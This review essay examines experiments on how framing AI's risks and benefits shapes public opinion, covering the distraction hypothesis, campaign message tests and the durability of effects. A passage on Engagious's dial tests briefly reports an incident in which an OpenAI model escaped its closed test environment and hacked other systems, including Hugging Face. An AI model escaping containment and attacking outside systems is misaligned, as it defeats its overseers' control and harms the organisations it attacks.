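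The probability of rapid progress and the expected share of the panel choosing "rapid" are different quantities. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%, not 20%. The institute asked about the panel's votes because it can check them in 2030 and score the forecasts. It corrected the report after readers pointed out the error, but at least one respondent had also misread the question, so it is unclear what the 23% measures.

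## Does stressing a different danger or benefit change what people think about AI?

People who study the harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation, often complain that talk of human extinction draws attention away from those harms. This claim, known as the distraction hypothesis, is about emphasis framing. The weights in Druckman's weighted sum add up to 1, so a message that gives extinction more weight must give something else less.

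*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the hypothesis in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants saw five news headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group that saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome is within ten years, or how significant it would be.

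Readers of the existential headlines rated AI as more capable of causing existential catastrophe than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a 5-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The distraction hypothesis predicts that the same headlines would lower ratings of immediate harms. The table gives those ratings.

| Rating of immediate harms | First test | Repeated in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
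| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes go in the opposite direction from what the hypothesis predicts. The exception, a fall in perceived impact, just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests (p = .051). That fall did not recur in Study 3, where the margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 0.2 points. People in that study rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and about equally serious if they happened, regardless of what they had read.

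This is good evidence that people don't stop believing in one danger when they read about another, but weaker evidence about how much weight they give each one. A participant can rate both dangers a 9, whereas a voter or a legislator has to choose which one to act on. A stricter test would make people choose, for example by dividing a budget between the two. Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings and petition signatures in their earlier studies, but they base their argument on the ratings.

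*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats the result as an instance of a general rule that fears about AI add to each other. That may hold for individuals, who can worry about several things at once, but research funding and parliamentary time are more limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals, but points out that they leave open the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulation, which no survey experiment could settle.

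### Benefits or risks

In a study published in *Science Communication* in 2025, Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen gave Americans a mock news story of just over 400 words. The study ran in May 2024. One version of the story described how AI would improve health care, work, public safety and education. The other covered the same topics but warned of harm. On education, the first version promised teaching tailored to each student, while the second said students might no longer learn to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers. A control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI, which the other groups also read.

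On a 7-point scale, the article on benefits made people's expectations of AI's effects 0.40 points more positive, and the article on risks made them 0.80 points more negative. Agreement that the benefits outweigh the risks rose by 0.24 after the first article and fell by 0.67 after the second. The paper gives the same two figures for support for developing AI, which may be a copying error. Reading about risks raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while reading about benefits had no clear effect on it.

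The risks article had the larger effect each time, but it may have been the better article, so the result does not show that bad news about AI is more persuasive in general. The groups may also have differed before they read anything. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. This rule could not apply to the control group, which ended up with 1,330 people, compared with 829 and 877 in the article groups. If the three groups started out equal, the article groups lost more than a third of their members, and those who remained may have been more interested in the subject.

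In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues found much smaller effects when they framed AI with a single sentence. Palm and colleagues report that support for developing AI was 58% among people who read no framing sentence, 59% among those who read that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, and 55% among those who read that it brings many dangers and could end humanity.

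Palm and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of detail. This seems right, but it means their experiment measures more than emphasis. One sentence about familiar hopes or fears adds little to what people know, while a 400-word article probably tells many readers something new about medical diagnosis or surveillance. The article also combines so many points that nobody can tell which of them affected readers' opinions.

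### Which danger should a campaign stress?

Groups that want AI regulated disagree about which danger to stress. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue for stressing jobs and children. To find out which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, a respondent saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Jobs scored highest, followed by children, and existential risk scored lowest.

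The researchers randomly chose which messages appeared together, but they did not assign people to different themes and had no control group. The scores therefore rank the messages against each other but do not show whether any of them changed anyone's mind. A message can rank last and still affect people who see it on its own, as Hoes and Gilardi's existential headlines did.

Each theme had three messages, so one bad message can also pull down the theme's average. Mental health's average fell because of a single line about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. The abstract calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the paper's results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds. Focus groups also weaken the case for jobs. Participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat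 from AI to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

The authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for ways to mobilize the public on AI, the campaign agency Blue State, and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They have a stake in finding a message that works, but no obvious reason to want messages about existential risk to do badly, since they want governments to guard against that risk. They plan to campaign on everyday harms to win rules on testing, audits and liability, and then use those rules against catastrophic risks as well.

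The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that advises advocates on communication, wants people to see AI as a matter of social justice, with existential fears "pushed to the background". Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data, adding that AI is not conscious, and giving examples of harm to Black, Brown and low-income communities.

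In three survey experiments, 7,867 American adults read one of 32 messages or, in the control groups, none. Agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 6.5% higher than in the control group among people who read a message describing AI as echoing the interests of the powerful. It was 1.75% higher among those who read a version about bias alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The surveys also asked about policies, but the results FrameWorks Institute presents to support its recommendations all concern beliefs about bias and human involvement. The surveys ran from July 2022 to March 2023, so some participants answered before ChatGPT came out.

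None of the 32 messages was about extinction, so the experiments cannot show that present harms make a better subject. The evidence that existential fears recede comes from interviews and from six focus groups with 36 people in total. Participants who had said that AI might take over seemed reassured when they read that it has no consciousness. That is a change in belief rather than emphasis, and the reassurance is doubtful because a system does not have to be conscious to escape human control. If the effect is real, it also means that talk of present harms reduces concern about future ones, which is the reverse of the concern that talk of future harms distracts from present ones.

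Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends raising present dangers before catastrophic ones. In July and August 2026, Engagious tested scripts on conservative and liberal men and women using dial tests, in which members of a focus group turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. The recommended script starts with present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children. It then describes a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment and hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face. It raises catastrophe after that and ends with specific regulations.

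The first version of the script supported the claim about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei rather than with the incident. The warnings convinced liberals fairly well, but not conservatives. When Engagious replaced them with the incident, participants took catastrophic risk much more seriously. But there was no control group, and the summary omits the number of participants. No group heard the same material in a different order, so the tests don't show that present harms need to come first. Participants in the first round supported the proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

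### The case for talking about extinction

Of the studies that compare dangers, only Hoes and Gilardi's has a control group. Its headlines about extinction raised concern about existential risk without consistently reducing concern about anything else, so a campaigner who talks about jobs can apparently talk about extinction as well.

A campaign that leaves out extinction may also win the wrong policies. Retraining workers, for example, does nothing to keep an advanced AI system under human control. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that their approach might achieve nothing beyond age restrictions on chatbots. Someone who thinks extinction is the greatest danger but talks only about jobs, because jobs poll better, is also not being fully candid, and such selective emphasis can mislead even careful listeners.

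*Big bang, low bar* defends discussing the risk of extinction from AI against a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which called for an end to talk of an AI "doomsday" while AI poses risks today. As its title suggests, the paper argues that the greater the possible disaster, the lower the probability at which it deserves attention. This argument concerns what people should discuss, so it would hold even if warnings about extinction were ineffective in a campaign.

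Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why stressing a different danger or benefit changes what people think about AI. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers that have no link to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that any of these applies to AI. They also discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many had lived through the Second World War. If that explains the film's influence, people can face the idea of mass death once they have a real event to connect it to. The Hugging Face incident may have been a small event of that kind for Engagious's participants.

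### New information on the same danger

Most of Engagious's participants had not heard of the incident, so by the two-step test the revised script gave them new information as well as a new emphasis. The firm also made other changes between rounds, such as replacing the argument that AI makes people dumber with the argument that it is dehumanizing, so the improvement can't be credited to the incident alone.

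The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran a cleaner experiment, which UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarizes. Each of 2,440 American adults read either no forecast or one saying that AI could cause widespread job loss by 2026, 2030 or 2060. All three forecasts stressed the same danger, so any difference in their effects would have come from the date.

Shorter timelines generally did not increase worry about losing jobs, or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Compared with the control group, the three forecasts taken together did raise concern about unemployment caused by technology, but they did not change views on policy.

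New information is therefore not always stronger than emphasis, possibly because people have to believe it. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, and the researchers suggest it may have seemed more credible than claims of imminent disruption. The survey took place in March 2024, when 2026 was less than two years away. A prediction is easier to dismiss than an incident that has already happened, which might explain why Engagious saw a larger response.

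### What people do, and what lasts

Many people have heard that AI could destroy jobs or create them, so a politician who predicts one or the other mostly changes the emphasis. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such predictions in a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Participants read either no statement or a fictitious politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation. They then said whether politicians should intervene and why.

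In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The larger effect is about 0.14 standard deviations, a third of the average in earlier experiments on political framing. The pessimistic statement also made people 12 points more likely to give job losses as a reason, mainly among those who had started out optimistic. This is what we would expect from emphasis framing, because people who already worried about jobs had less room to increase the weight they gave to jobs. However, each statement also included promises of policies to match its outlook, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of emphasis.

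The balanced statement combined competing frames but still raised demand for intervention by 4 points, which suggests that the pessimistic half was stronger. The politician in this statement also promised policies both to promote AI and to protect workers, which may have contributed to the increase.

Participants could also choose a petition to sign on Change.org. In the control group, 45% said they would sign one. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered this share by 3 and 3.5 percentage points, respectively. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect, so the paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", is too broad. Only about 3% of participants went on to sign. The researchers could not match those signatures to the statements people had read, so they could compare the groups only on what people said they would do.

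Few of the other studies looked at behavior at all, and none of them checked whether the effects lasted:

| Study | Control group | Competing frames | Delayed measure | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Yes | No | No | Petition, not in the main results |
| Palm and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| FrameWorks Institute (surveys) | Yes | No | No | No |
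| Engagious | No | Opposing script, no measure of its effect on the first | No | No |
| Menon and Zhang | Yes | No | No | No |
| Battiston and colleagues | Yes | Balanced statement | After about two months | Petition |

Battiston and colleagues resurveyed 2,991 of their participants in December 2024 and January 2025. By then, the groups no longer differed in whether they wanted politicians to intervene or in which policies they supported. The follow-up was large enough that the original gap of about 9 points between the optimistic and pessimistic groups would probably have shown up if it had lasted. Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government came between the two surveys and may have helped erase the gap, but a real campaign would also have to compete with other news.
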